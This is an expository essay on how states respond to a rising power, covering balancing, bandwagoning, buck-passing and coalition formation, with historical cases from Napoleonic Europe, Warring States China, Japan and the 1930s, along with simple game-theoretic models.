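France would most like to punish a neighbour that stays out of the coalition against it, because it then gets the neighbour's land without having to fight a coalition. Its next preference is to reward a neighbour that stays out, then to punish one that joins, and last to reward one that joins. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they meet only once, the neighbour does better by joining whatever France does, France does better by punishing whatever the neighbour does, and they end up at war. If they deal with each other repeatedly, both can settle for their second choice, with the neighbour staying out and France rewarding it.

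Whiteneck changes the payoffs by assuming that France will always threaten. He also assumes that a neighbour under threat is better off staying out of a coalition against France unless Britain provides money, troops and ships, in which case joining becomes its best option. British subsidies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in the following decade. But while British support could bring a state into the war, it was not enough to win a war on the continent. Austria fought with British subsidies in 1805 and 1809 and lost both times.

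A combination of mistreatment and weakness finally united the great powers. Schweller, following Schroeder, stresses the mistreatment. Napoleon had taken a third of Prussia's territory and stationed troops there until it paid an indemnity of no fixed size. He overthrew his allies, the Spanish royal family, in 1808 and invaded Russia, another ally, in 1812. In terms of the game, he kept punishing states that had stayed out, so states no longer gained anything by staying out.

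But Prussia and Austria had grievances for years and still sent soldiers to Russia with Napoleon. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, after most of that army had died. Austria first offered to mediate, then declared war in August after Napoleon rejected its terms. Bavaria switched in October, a few days before the decisive battle of Leipzig, once the allies had guaranteed its independence. By February 1814 the coalition had twice as many troops as France. Everyone wanted to leave because of their grievances, but the losses in Russia explain the timing. A rising power that had kept its army and paid its allies might have faced no such coalition.

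### Accepting a hierarchy in East Asia

In Europe, even states that sided with France usually expected the arrangement to be temporary. By contrast, the political scientist David Kang argues that weaker states in East Asia accepted a dominant China for centuries between about 1300 and 1900. His account is a chapter of Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*. The editors think most of what scholars believe about balancing comes from modern Europe. They also treat hierarchy as a matter of degree, so a group of states can be formally independent and still have a recognised leader.

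China led through the tribute system. Neighbouring rulers sent envoys with gifts and acknowledged the emperor's higher rank. In return, the emperor recognised their titles and let them trade, and they kept governing their countries much as they liked. According to USC Dornsife's *Strong China Has Meant Peace in East Asia, Not Conflict*, Kang counts only two large wars between China and Korea, Vietnam or Japan from 1368 to 1841. One was the Ming dynasty's occupation of Vietnam in the early fifteenth century. The other began in 1592, when the Japanese ruler Hideyoshi sent more than 160,000 troops to Korea, an invasion Kang describes in *East Asia Before the West*.

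*East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries* acknowledges that this peace did not extend to the nomadic and semi-nomadic peoples to China's north and west, whom the same four countries fought constantly. One of those northern peoples, the Manchus, conquered China in the seventeenth century.

Kang argues that the weaker states accepted China's position because they thought it legitimate. He points out that they adopted Chinese and Confucian ideas voluntarily and used the tribute system with one another, and he sees no sign that they privately mocked the Chinese.

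One objection is that China was so much stronger that its neighbours had no real choice. Korea's experience supports this. The Manchus invaded Korea twice and forced it to submit in 1637, before they had taken Beijing. Korean courtiers honoured the Ming dynasty for generations after it fell and regarded their new overlords as barbarians, so Korea's obedience didn't depend on respect. Japan, across the sea, had the most freedom of the three, and its rulers stopped sending tribute missions in the middle of the sixteenth century.

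Vietnam is harder to fit into the objection because it drove out the Ming army in the 1420s, though it then sent tribute anyway. In *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, Hui concludes that peace came from costly failure rather than a peaceful culture. Campaigns in Vietnam or Korea could empty the treasury and drive peasants to revolt, and each dynasty had to learn this for itself.

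Hui's explanation seems the stronger one, although it doesn't exclude Kang's. Vietnam did not have the resources to become China's equal, and China could not sustain the effort needed to rule Vietnam, so tribute suited both. Shared Confucian language probably made the bargain easier to strike and keep, but its terms were mild because Vietnam had shown that it could resist.

The East Asian case also provides little evidence about how neighbours respond to a rising power. China had been the largest power in the region for many centuries, so its neighbours were already used to accepting its rank.

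### Powell's choice between three options

Robert Powell, an American political scientist, used game theory to ask when joining the stronger side makes sense. His 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power* includes a model of alliances among three states. One state attacks another, and the third can wait, join the victim or join the attacker. The winners then share what they have taken, and nobody can enforce a promise about the shares.

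If the third state joins the stronger side, it is more likely to win, but afterwards it has to bargain with a much stronger partner. If it waits, it avoids losses from fighting and lets the others wear each other down, but it may then face the winner alone. The choice depends largely on how much armies gain by combining. Powell found no general tendency to balance. The third state tends to wait where combining forces adds little and to join in where it adds a lot, more often on the attacker's side.

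A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-offs. A rising power with 50 percent of all resources attacks a victim with 20 percent, and a third state has the other 30 percent. The winning side takes the losing side's resources. If the third state waits, it must later fight the winner, which by then holds 70 percent. The table gives the third state's expected share of all resources, before subtracting resources lost in fighting.

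| Rule | Joins the rising power | Joins the victim | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning follow strength, and allies split in proportion to strength | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Odds follow the square of strength, and allies split in proportion to strength | 35 | 30 | 16 |
| Odds and split both follow the square of strength | 25 | 35 | 16 |

Under the first rule, joining the rising power gives an 80 percent chance of winning 30/80 of the prize, and joining the victim gives a 50 percent chance of winning 30/50 of it. The expected share is 30 percent either way. Since fighting brings losses, waiting is best.

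The second rule makes combined armies stronger than the sum of their separate strengths. The rising power and its new partner win 94 percent of the time, and joining is the third state's best choice. When the attacker is stronger than its victim, the third state never does better by balancing unless it is itself stronger than the attacker. Waiting becomes dangerous because the winner is too strong to resist.

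The third rule reverses the choice. The partners are still just as likely to win, but afterwards the rising power uses its strength to take most of the prize. The third state is better off with the weak partner, as Waltz said. In this example, the decision depends on whether the third state believes the rising power will share fairly once it no longer needs help.

### Paying for acceptance

Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, studies selective accommodation, in which a state makes concessions to some potential enemies to keep them from uniting with others. An expansionist state uses it to stop a blocking coalition from forming, by persuading some likely members to join its side, stay out of the conflict or leave the resistance to others. His main example is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939. The two governments divided Eastern Europe between them in a secret protocol,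 and Germany could then attack Poland without having to fight the Soviets.

A state can quickly reward a partner with land, but the land makes the partner stronger. The Soviet gains of 1939 and 1940 gave Stalin more territory between Moscow and the German army. Partners may also quarrel over the spoils. In 1500 Ferdinand of Aragon and Louis XII of France agreed to seize the kingdom of Naples, and their later quarrel over it started nearly sixty years of wars.

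Protection requires less of the rising power and gives the protected state a reason to want that power to stay strong. Romania joined Germany's side in the Second World War largely for protection against the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria, all of which wanted Romanian territory.

Trade works more slowly, and it can attract governments without any threat behind it. Whiteneck argues that Britain was the real beneficiary of bandwagoning in this period. For fifty years before 1792 it had signed commercial agreements that cut tariffs on both sides, and by 1786 the countries in this network accounted for 54 percent of world trade and 73 percent of European trade. Napoleon's system instead required his allies to stop trading with Britain. This difference probably helps explain why governments kept returning to the British side, although Britain also did not seek their territory. Money alone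 seems to have less influence. Schweller reports Walt's finding that American and Soviet aid had little effect by itself on which side Middle Eastern governments took.

Whatever the rising power offers, each acceptance changes the position of the states that have not yet decided. In the five-actor case, if one of the four others joins the rising power in year zero, the remaining three can still outweigh the pair, but only if all of them refuse to follow. The next state to get an offer can therefore demand a lot in return, but it must also judge whether the other two will hold firm. If it accepts, the rising power's side has 65 percent. The last two can't stop that side even together, so the rising power has little need to offer them anything. A government that expects the others to give in therefore has good reason to accept early, while it can still get something in return.

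States that have already joined also become harder to win back. Hungary's hold on its new territory depended on Germany's success, and Hungary lost that territory when Germany was defeated. A state in this position has a stake in the rising power's next victory even if it dislikes that power.

States that have accepted a rising power can also turn against it, as they did with Napoleon, if it stops rewarding them or attacks them. Schweller thinks Hitler made the same mistake. By 1941 his offers had kept his opponents divided long enough for Germany to dominate most of Europe. That June he invaded the Soviet Union, and in December he declared war on the United States.

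## The case that opponents fail to unite in time

Hitler had to buy off only some of his opponents, because others failed to unite against him in time. Britain and France had nothing to gain from a Germany that dominated Europe, and until about 1938 they could probably have stopped it, especially with Czechoslovak or Soviet help. Yet they let it rearm, take Austria and break up Czechoslovakia before they went to war. Scholars mostly blame such failures on three things: each government hopes that another will do the work, quarrels at home keep it from acting, or it fears what its allies will do after they win.

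### Leaving the work to others

Stopping a rising power benefits every state it might have dominated, including those that did nothing to help. Economists call this kind of benefit a collective good, and Kaufman and colleagues note that, on this view, states under anarchy will usually provide too little of it.

In the five-actor case, each of the four smaller actors stands to lose five points over ten years. Suppose any two of them could stop the rise in year zero by giving up three points each. Both would be better off than if nobody acted, but each would do better still if two of the others acted, since it would then lose nothing. If all four reason this way, they wait, and soon two are no longer enough to stop the rise.

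Great powers sometimes make the opposite mistake to hanging back and follow their allies into war, as they did in 1914 after a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) calls this chain-ganging, after prisoners on a single chain who all go over the edge when one stumbles. Waltz thought that both mistakes come easily when several great powers have similar strength, because each needs allies it cannot control. Christensen and Snyder object that a theory which allows for a policy and its opposite can't explain either.

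Christensen and Snyder argue that whether governments commit to an ally early or wait depends on whether they believe attack or defence has the advantage. If attackers usually win quickly, an ally may collapse within weeks and leave the others exposed, so they must promise help in advance and send it at once. If defenders have the advantage, the same ally can probably hold out alone for years, and even if it loses, the war will exhaust the winner. Waiting then seems fairly safe and seems to require little sacrifice. Christensen and Snyder limit the argument to systems with several great powers. When there are only two, neither needs its allies to survive, and neither can expect a smaller state to stop the other.

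French policy before 1914 fits this well. After Russia gave France only lukewarm support in a 1911 crisis with Germany over Morocco, French leaders began to worry more about Russia abandoning them than about Russia dragging them into a Balkan war. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. His war minister scolded a Russian officer for Russia's weak response to Austrian military measures.

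Christensen and Snyder use Russia's behaviour to reject a simpler theory, that states balance when they expect to be the next victim and pass the buck when they expect someone else to be. In 1910 Russia's General Staff thought that Germany would attack Russia first in a war over the Balkans, but it still resisted a tighter commitment to France. A few years later it expected Germany to attack France first, which gave Russia a good reason to wait. Russia promised an early offensive instead, because its planners feared that France would lose quickly and leave Russia to fight Germany alone. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, and the Germans destroyed a force of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

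Britain could be more cautious because the Channel protected it. It sent about four divisions at first and did not commit fully until 1916, when France was close to exhaustion.

Chain-ganging did stop a rising power. Germany failed to knock out France in 1914 and eventually lost the war, but millions of people on the allied side died. The allied governments had also wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage, when trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Christensen and Snyder suggest that people learn too much from the last big war, and that generals left to themselves prefer to attack. By the late 1930s, tanks and aircraft had given attackers a much better chance, but most governments expected another war of trenches.

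### Germany's opponents in the 1930s

| Date | What Germany did | What the others did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1935 | Brought back conscription | Britain, France and Italy protested together; in June Britain signed a treaty that let Germany build a fleet up to 35 percent the size of its own |
| March 1936 | Sent troops into the Rhineland, which it had agreed to keep demilitarised | France urged Britain to take the lead, and neither acted |
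| March 1938 | Annexed Austria | Protested |
| September 1938 | Demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia | Britain and France agreed at Munich |
| March 1939 | Occupied the Czech lands | Britain and France promised to defend Poland |
| September 1939 | Invaded Poland | Britain and France declared war but barely attacked; the Soviet Union took eastern Poland |
| May 1940 | Invaded France and the Low Countries | The Soviet Union stayed out |

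Each step in Germany's expansion made the next one easier. By breaking up Czechoslovakia, for example, Germany removed an enemy with 34 divisions and gained the Skoda arms works.

Military numbers alone do not easily explain why France refused to fight Germany in 1938 and then went to war in 1939, when conditions were worse. In September 1938 Hitler planned to send most of his army against Czechoslovakia, leaving eight divisions to face the French, who would have outnumbered them by seven to one. Germany's western fortifications then had 517 bunkers. A year later they had 11,283, with 35 divisions available behind them.

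Christensen and Snyder think the difference was Britain, which offered no help in a war over Czechoslovakia but by 1939 had promised to defend Poland and enlarge its own army. The French believed they would lose a long war alone but win a defensive one with full British support, so they tried to shift part of the burden of fighting to Britain. General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", but told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint attack would surely succeed. Alexander Cadogan, a British official, suspected that the French meant to make a token attack, bring Britain into the war, and then stay behind their own fortifications until a British army arrived.

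Britain also tried to shift the burden of defense to its ally. France had left the route through Belgium outside the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortresses, partly so that Britain would have to help defend it. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the British war minister, argued that Britain should announce that it would never send an army, so that France would have to extend the line to the sea at its own expense. Each government correctly believed that the other could do more, but together they did too little.

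Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not fight other countries' wars for them. He had offered to help Czechoslovakia in 1938 if France did so too, but the offer committed him to little, because the Soviet Union had no border with Germany and Poland would not let Soviet troops through. He also overestimated how well armies could defend against attack. One of his generals had come back from the Spanish Civil War and convinced him that massed tank attacks could not succeed. When France fell in 1940 he asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

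Stalin's surprise is the best evidence for the theory, because he seems to have believed what he said. The French evidence is weaker because Gamelin changed his estimate of the defence to suit his audience, which suggests he wanted to pass the buck and looked for military reasons afterwards. Christensen and Snyder accept this, but they argue that the French did believe in the strength of the defence. If the French had only wanted to avoid casualties, they would have let Hitler go east rather than promise to defend Poland.

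One rival explanation, hostility between capitalist France and the communist Soviet Union, can't be the whole reason they failed to ally, since republican France had allied with the tsar in the 1890s. Christensen and Snyder also reject the lack of a common border with Germany as an explanation, because Stalin had one after September 1939 and still stayed out. That seems too quick. Hitler had by then given him half of Poland, so he may have stood aside as much because of that bribe as because he had faith in the French army. Another weakness is that Christensen and Snyder built their theory to explain these two world wars, which leaves little evidence to test it on.

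If the theory is right, a rising power benefits when its opponents overestimate one another, because each then sees no urgent need to help.

### Divided governments

Christensen and Snyder treat each government as if it were one person weighing risks. Schweller, who had earlier sorted states into lions, lambs, jackals and wolves, later looked at disagreements inside them. In his article *Unanswered Threats*, underbalancing includes failing to recognise a dangerous threat, choosing not to react to one and reacting feebly. His later book of the same name has a fairly strict definition, which Stangler quotes in a review. The aggressor must be dangerous and impossible to appease, and the state's own efforts must be essential to deter or defeat it. Luxembourg could not have underbalanced against Hitler on this definition, because nothing it did would have mattered.

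Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* explains the failure to unite by four conditions inside a country. Elite consensus is how far leaders agree that there is a threat and on how serious it is. Elite cohesion is whether they can work together or have split into factions. These two mostly affect whether a government wants to act. Social cohesion, meaning how far citizens feel they belong to one society with fair rules, affects whether the government can raise soldiers and taxes. So does the government's vulnerability, because a shaky government may fall if it asks for sacrifices.

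France in March 1936 had most of these problems. It had a caretaker government and an election seven weeks away, and its generals said they couldn't move against the Rhineland without calling up reservists. Many conservatives feared the coming alliance of socialists and communists at least as much as they feared Germany. France went through more than ten governments between 1933 and 1939, so any policy that needed years of steady spending was hard to sustain.

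Domestic division seems to explain why France couldn't take the lead better than it explains why no other country did. Chamberlain had a large majority in Parliament, and most of his party supported appeasement. Stalin passed the buck even though he did not have to worry about voters or rival parties.

Schweller also studies France from 1877 to 1913 and the war of 1864 to 1870 between Paraguay and an alliance of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. Paraguay was far smaller than Brazil, but at the start it had more soldiers ready than either of its large neighbours. Argentina had only just emerged from a long civil conflict, and neither it nor Brazil had prepared for war. The allies eventually won, and a terrible number of Paraguayans died. The case suggests that a big enough margin of resources can make up for a late response, although a rising power reduces that margin every year it keeps growing.

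One advantage of this theory over Schweller's animal types is that a researcher can observe a divided parliament or an unpopular government before the threat arrives. Whether a rising power is impossible to appease is harder to judge in advance. Historians know that Hitler was, but French and British politicians disagreed about this in 1936.

### Fear of one's own allies

A government that recognises the threat and can raise an army may still refuse to join a coalition, because victory would leave it alone with a stronger partner. In 478 BC many Greek cities accepted Athens as the leader of a league against Persia. Within a generation Athens was using force to stop members from leaving.

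The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this fear in 2008. They studied ruling groups such as military juntas, whose members, like states, have little chance of enforcing each other's promises. In their model, any set of members can combine against the rest. The more powerful side always wins and removes the losers. The survivors keep the power they had and can then turn on one another.

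Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, illustrate the model with four members who have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members together have 21, so they can remove the strongest. But the member with 11 would then remove the other two, who have only 10 between them. The two weakest foresee this and refuse to join. The strongest member can't expand either, because alone it is weaker than the other three together, and anyone who helped it remove one rival would be removed next. The strongest therefore keeps its position.

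The outcome here depends on how the coalition's strength is divided. If the three weaker members had 8, 7 and 6, they would still have 21 in total, but none of them could remove the other two. No pair would attack the third either, because the weaker of the pair would then be defenseless against its partner. These three could safely unite against the 20.

Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan (2019) in which members can destroy some of their own power to make their promises believable. That would fail with the original numbers, because the member with 11 would have to drop to 10 before the other two were safe from it, leaving the three with only 20, which is not enough to win. If it could instead transfer two points to the weakest member, the powers would be 9, 7 and 5, still totaling 21, and the coalition would be safe for all of them.

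In Polborn and Polborn's model, the stronger side doesn't always win. Attackers with strength *a* beat defenders with strength *d* with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α), where α measures how reliably greater strength brings victory. When α is 1, a side with 60 percent of the strength wins 60 percent of the time. At very high values of α, the stronger side wins almost every time.

For example, three actors with shares of 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40 each keep their share if they stay at peace. If the two weaker actors attack the strongest and win, the weakest then has to win a second war against its former ally, because the stronger of two survivors gains by attacking whenever α is above 1.

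| α | Chance that the two weaker actors beat the strongest | Chance that the weakest then beats its partner | Weakest actor's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 47% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 69% | 43% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 98% | 21% | 0.20 |

For α = 2, the first probability is 0.60² divided by 0.60² + 0.40², or 0.36/0.52. The second is 0.28² divided by 0.28² + 0.32², or about 0.078/0.181. Their product is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.28 the weakest actor already has, so it joins. At α = 10 it expects only 0.20 and refuses. It switches from joining to refusing at an α of about 6.3.

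So the weakest actor is more willing to join a coalition against the strongest when the outcome of war depends heavily on chance. If the stronger side nearly always wins, the coalition is almost certain to beat the strongest actor, but the weakest actor's partner is then very likely to beat the weakest.

Refusing does not guarantee peace, however. At α = 10 the middle actor can attack the strongest on its own. If the weakest stays out, it will probably face the strongest next, and its expected share falls below 0.05. Joining still gives it 0.20, so it joins, and the middle actor attacks because it expects the weakest to join. Polborn and Polborn see a resemblance to 1914, when Serbia and Austria-Hungary could draw in Russia and Germany, which were less keen to start a war.

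Both models also assume that shares stay the same for as long as peace lasts, which isn't true when one power is rising. If the strongest actor grows to 0.55 while the other two shrink in proportion, it is stronger than both combined and gains by attacking. At α = 10, the weakest can then expect a share of only about 0.025. If the weakest foresaw this, it would accept 0.20 today. Distrust of allies therefore explains a refusal best when the weak actor doubts that the rise will continue.

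A small actor can be even more exposed when the model includes the destruction caused by war. In one of Polborn and Polborn's examples, three actors hold shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and a war destroys more when the sides are evenly matched. The strongest attacks the weakest, and the middle actor doesn't intervene because it doesn't fear being next. A war between the two survivors would be too destructive for either to want.

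Their historical example is Stalin's rise after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, and then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev. Trotsky stayed out of the second fight until 1926, when he joined Zinoviev and Kamenev, who had already lost much of their power. Stalin turned on Bukharin's group last. At each stage his partners could have joined his victims against him, but the two groups had spent years fighting each other.

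### How Qin defeated six rivals

In the fourth century BC, seven large kingdoms competed for power in China. Qin, in the far west, had long been one of the weaker ones, but by 221 BC it had conquered the other six and founded the first Chinese empire. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares these kingdoms with the states of early modern Europe and examines why both systems had balancing but only one ended in conquest.

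For more than three centuries, the Chinese system looked much like the European one. An alliance led by the state of Qi checked the expansion of Chu in 656 BC. Qi's armies later stopped Wei, and a coalition crushed Qi in 284 BC.

Qin began reforms in 356 BC. It appointed officials by merit rather than birth and extended its administration down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced beyond what he needed to live, and conscripted him. Soldiers could earn land and honours, while deserters faced torture or death. Before the reforms, by Hui's count, Qin started 11 of 161 wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

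Qin's rivals knew they should unite. Diplomats called uniting the weaker states against Qin *hezong*, and Qin's strategy of dividing them *lianheng*. Yet the weaker states formed only eight alliances in response to the 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

One reason was that the six kept attacking one another. Of the 95 wars, 27 were among them, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting a neighbour. It was also hard to tell which state was the main threat. Until the 280s Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and Qin encouraged the coalition that ruined Qi. Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since a coalition against one would-be hegemon can clear the way for the next.

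Qin also worked to keep its enemies apart. In 312 BC it was weaker than both Qi and Chu, which were allies. The king of Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is roughly half a kilometre) to break the alliance, but handed over only six after Chu did so. Chu attacked in anger and lost badly, and Qi did not help. In 279 BC Qin wanted to invade Chu without risking an attack from Zhao, and Zhao agreed to make peace, although Qin was by then clearly the strongest state. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, the alliance fell apart, and Qin never faced another effective one.

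Some of these stories are probably too neat. The main surviving accounts come from the Han dynasty, which replaced Qin and had good reason to make it look treacherous. Hui herself gives most of the credit to the reforms, without which the tricks would have gained Qin very little. But the alliance victories suggest that Qin could still be beaten when its rivals fought together.

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the period, thought that China would go to a ruler with no taste for killing, according to The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008). It was instead unified by Qin, a very different state, which didn't wait for its neighbours to accept it or need them to share a vision of the future. Chu, Zhao and the officials in Wei each wanted something that Qin could offer that year.

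### Japan, 1568–1590

Japan went through a similar period of war among regional lords. For about a century after 1467, none of them came close to dominating the others. Then Oda Nobunaga took the capital, Kyoto, in 1568, and his successor Toyotomi Hideyoshi finished unifying the country in 1590.

In the early 1570s Nobunaga provoked a coalition of the Asakura and Azai families, the powerful lord Takeda Shingen, an armed Buddhist sect and eventually the shogun he had put in office. Its members never managed to attack together. Takeda died in 1573 in the middle of his campaign, and his army went home. Nobunaga destroyed the Asakura and the Azai a few months later, and the Takeda in 1582.

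Bad timing and Takeda's death probably did more to stop Japanese lords from uniting in time than the lack of a balance-of-power idea. That idea might have taught lords who resisted individually to combine against whoever was ahead, but lacking it is probably not the full explanation, given the size of the coalition against Nobunaga. Hideyoshi then made surrender more attractive by letting many defeated lords keep part of their land. The Chosokabe family submitted in 1585, kept one province out of four, and was fighting for him against the Shimazu the following year. When he attacked the Hojo in 1590, they had almost no potential allies left.

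### What has held coalitions together

Coalitions have done better when one member was willing to pay far more than its share. Its payments let partners fight a war they couldn't otherwise afford, and can also make the leader less frightening to them. In the example with powers of 11, 7 and 3, the coalition became possible once the strongest partner gave away some of its strength. From 1941 the United States sent its allies about $50 billion in food, trucks, weapons and other supplies, more than a fifth of it to the Soviet Union. This strengthened a government that many Americans distrusted, but it also made the Soviets less likely to lose or make a separate peace. Payments are not always enough, as Britain learned from its subsidies against Napoleon.

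Sharing a border with the threat also makes a state more likely to resist. Kaufman and colleagues explain that a neighbour is the most likely next victim and can defend itself from its own ground, while a distant state has to pay to move its army. France and Russia both bordered Germany in 1914 and fought at once. In China, Qi, at the opposite end of the system from Qin, stood by while Qin conquered the other five states between 230 and 222 BC, then surrendered almost without a fight. But a border also makes a state easier to frighten or bribe, as Stalin's conduct after 1939 suggests.

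Partners can also settle the division of the spoils before they win. When Argentina and Brazil, old rivals, allied against Paraguay in 1865, they wrote their future borders with it into a secret treaty and promised not to make peace separately. In AD 229 the kingdoms of Shu and Wu, the two weaker of the three states into which China had split after the Han dynasty, went further and agreed which provinces of the strongest state, Wei, each would get. They had fought each other only a few years earlier. They never conquered Wei, but they remained allies until it conquered Shu in 263.

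No authority above states can enforce an agreement between allies on how to divide their gains, so such agreements work best while the enemy is still dangerous. In March 1912 Serbia and Bulgaria agreed how to divide Macedonia if they took it from the Ottoman Empire, a declining power rather than a rising one. With Greece and Montenegro, they defeated the Ottomans in less than a year. Serbia then refused to hand over territory it had promised to Bulgaria, and in June 1913 Bulgaria attacked its former allies.

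## How large a share of power brings a coalition into being

Governments that wait too long to oppose a rising power usually do so because it doesn't yet seem strong enough to be worth a war. If states do unite against power, there should be some level of strength at which they stop waiting. Researchers can look for that level by comparing the leading state's strength in each period with the alliances others made against it.

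### A third of Europe's military strength

In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005), the American political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson used the size of armies to identify the leading land power and then looked for alliances that other great powers formed against it. Their study starts in 1495, when Venice, Milan, the Pope, Spain and the Habsburg emperor formed a league against Charles VIII of France, who had marched through Italy to take Naples.

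Levy and Thompson (2007) restate their finding in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders. The threshold was about a third of the system's military capabilities. So being the strongest is not enough to provoke a coalition, which amends the simplest version of Waltz's theory.

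A threshold of one third makes some arithmetical sense, because a state with that share is as strong as half of the other states' combined strength. Below it, states with half of the remaining strength can stop the leader while the rest stay out. In the five-actor case, the rising power passes one third in year two, when it reaches 34 percent and two of the others are no longer enough to stop it. Passing the buck then gets harder, because any coalition that works needs more than half of the remaining strength. But Levy and Thompson got their figure from the historical record, and Europe's great powers were never equal in size, so the match may be a coincidence.

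The data cover five centuries but include only a few states that came near a third of total power: the Habsburgs, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany twice. Ten observations from the wars of Louis XIV are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because they involve the same quarrels and the same people.

A bigger worry is that war itself raises the rising power's share. Suppose the five actors keep armies in proportion to their resources, so that the rising power has 300,000 soldiers and each of the others has 175,000. The rising power then doubles its army to attack a neighbour. Its share of all soldiers jumps from 30 to 46 percent, although its resources have not changed. Two neighbours ally against it and double their own armies, and its share falls to 36 percent. A researcher who looked only at the peaceful year and the war year would record no coalition at 30 percent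 and a coalition at 36, and might conclude that the threshold is a third, even though the coalition formed in response to the attack.

The European finding still has value, since a state that has just doubled its army is more dangerous and its neighbours are right to notice. But the measured share then reflects something close to Walt's offensive capability, and perhaps intentions too, while the question here is how much power a state can accumulate before it attacks anyone. The best remedy is to measure each state's share in the last year of peace and test whether it predicts the alliances that follow.

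Troop numbers are also an imperfect measure of power. Russia had the largest peacetime army in Europe in 1914, and the Soviet Union had far more soldiers than Germany in 1936, but neither was the most dangerous state at the time, at least judging by the wars that followed. Napoleon's army of 1812 included Austrian, Prussian, Bavarian and Polish troops, so France's share depends on whether one includes them.

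Alliances are also hard to count. In 1914 Britain had no treaty that obliged it to fight beside France, although the two general staffs had been planning together for years. Counting only treaty commitments would leave Britain out of the coalition against Germany until the war began.

### Leading sea powers

Britain was by many measures the strongest state in the world for much of the nineteenth century, and the other great powers did not combine against it. Levy and Thompson (2010) argue in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that this was normal. They think balance-of-power theory fits Europe and perhaps some other continental systems, but not the worldwide system of trade and naval power. Sea powers mostly want access to markets, while land powers may want their neighbours' territory.

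They tested this on the same five centuries, this time counting alliances against and with the leading naval power. As its share of naval strength rose, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with it more often than against it, and the alliances with it were larger. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern on land.

Levy and Thompson give a further reason in a passage quoted by the blog American Power (2010). Leading economic states often provide collective goods, such as safe shipping routes, and a continental great power might prefer to keep a naval leader that provides them. Levy and Thompson also think that a dominant land power threatens others by its very nature, whereas a dominant sea power threatens them only through particular actions.

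During the War of American Independence, Britain faced a coalition that was serious by the standards of European diplomacy. It formed when Britain was busy with a rebellion and interfering with other countries' trade. France joined the Americans in 1778, and Spain entered the war against Britain in 1779. Britain attacked the Dutch at the end of 1780, partly over their trade with its enemies. Meanwhile, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to protect neutral ships from British searches. Britain had no major ally, but the coalition did not last long after the war.

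Fiammenghi declined to use the naval results. He objects that Levy and Thompson treat Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers of a global maritime system and then find that nobody balanced against them. He argues that neither came close to hegemony, so other states had no reason to balance. That seems right, especially about Portugal, which Spain took over in 1580 without much difficulty. The objection is weaker against the results for Britain and the United States, which are the cases most people care about.

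Insularity could also explain the pattern. Britain is an island and the United States nearly counts as one, so Mearsheimer's point about oceans applies to both. Other great powers may have felt safe because of the water, and naval strength may have had little to do with it. A count of alliances also misses internal balancing, in which a state that fears a naval power builds its own warships, as Germany did from 1898.

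Levy and Thompson's explanation already depends on what a sea power wants to do on land, so it can account for most of the point about insularity. The point about internal balancing limits their result more. Their evidence concerns alliances, so it doesn't show whether the other powers felt safe or had found a better way to resist. The German case gives some support to both this objection and their explanation. Germany built its fleet in response to British naval power, but the fleet pushed Britain towards France and Russia, so the arms race ended with a coalition against Germany, the land power, and none against Britain, the sea power.

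The same share of power also means less at sea than on land. *Sea Power*, a study of more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, explains that naval strength tends to concentrate in fewer hands. Dockyards and battleships have high fixed costs, so a poor state can raise an army but hardly a fleet. Holding half of the world's battleships is a fairly ordinary lead, but a state with half of Europe's soldiers would have caused an emergency.

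A firm or a government that rises through trade and technology may therefore attract less opposition than one with the same share of power in land forces. It is uncertain how far this applies beyond navies, because the data include only about four leading sea powers, and they were also rich trading states on the edge of the continent.

### Assyria, Rome and the wider record

Kaufman and colleagues argue that the European evidence can disprove a theory based on it, but can't show that the theory holds elsewhere. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, therefore looked at eight other systems that together span more than two thousand years. They found no general tendency towards balance.

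One state usually ended up dominating these systems, and the researchers could have rejected the theory on that basis alone. They made the test more generous by also checking whether states had tried to balance and failed. But their definition of balancing was demanding. A state balances only if it aims to check a potential master of the whole system. A state that helps the strongest power against a local enemy is bandwagoning, however threatening that enemy may be.

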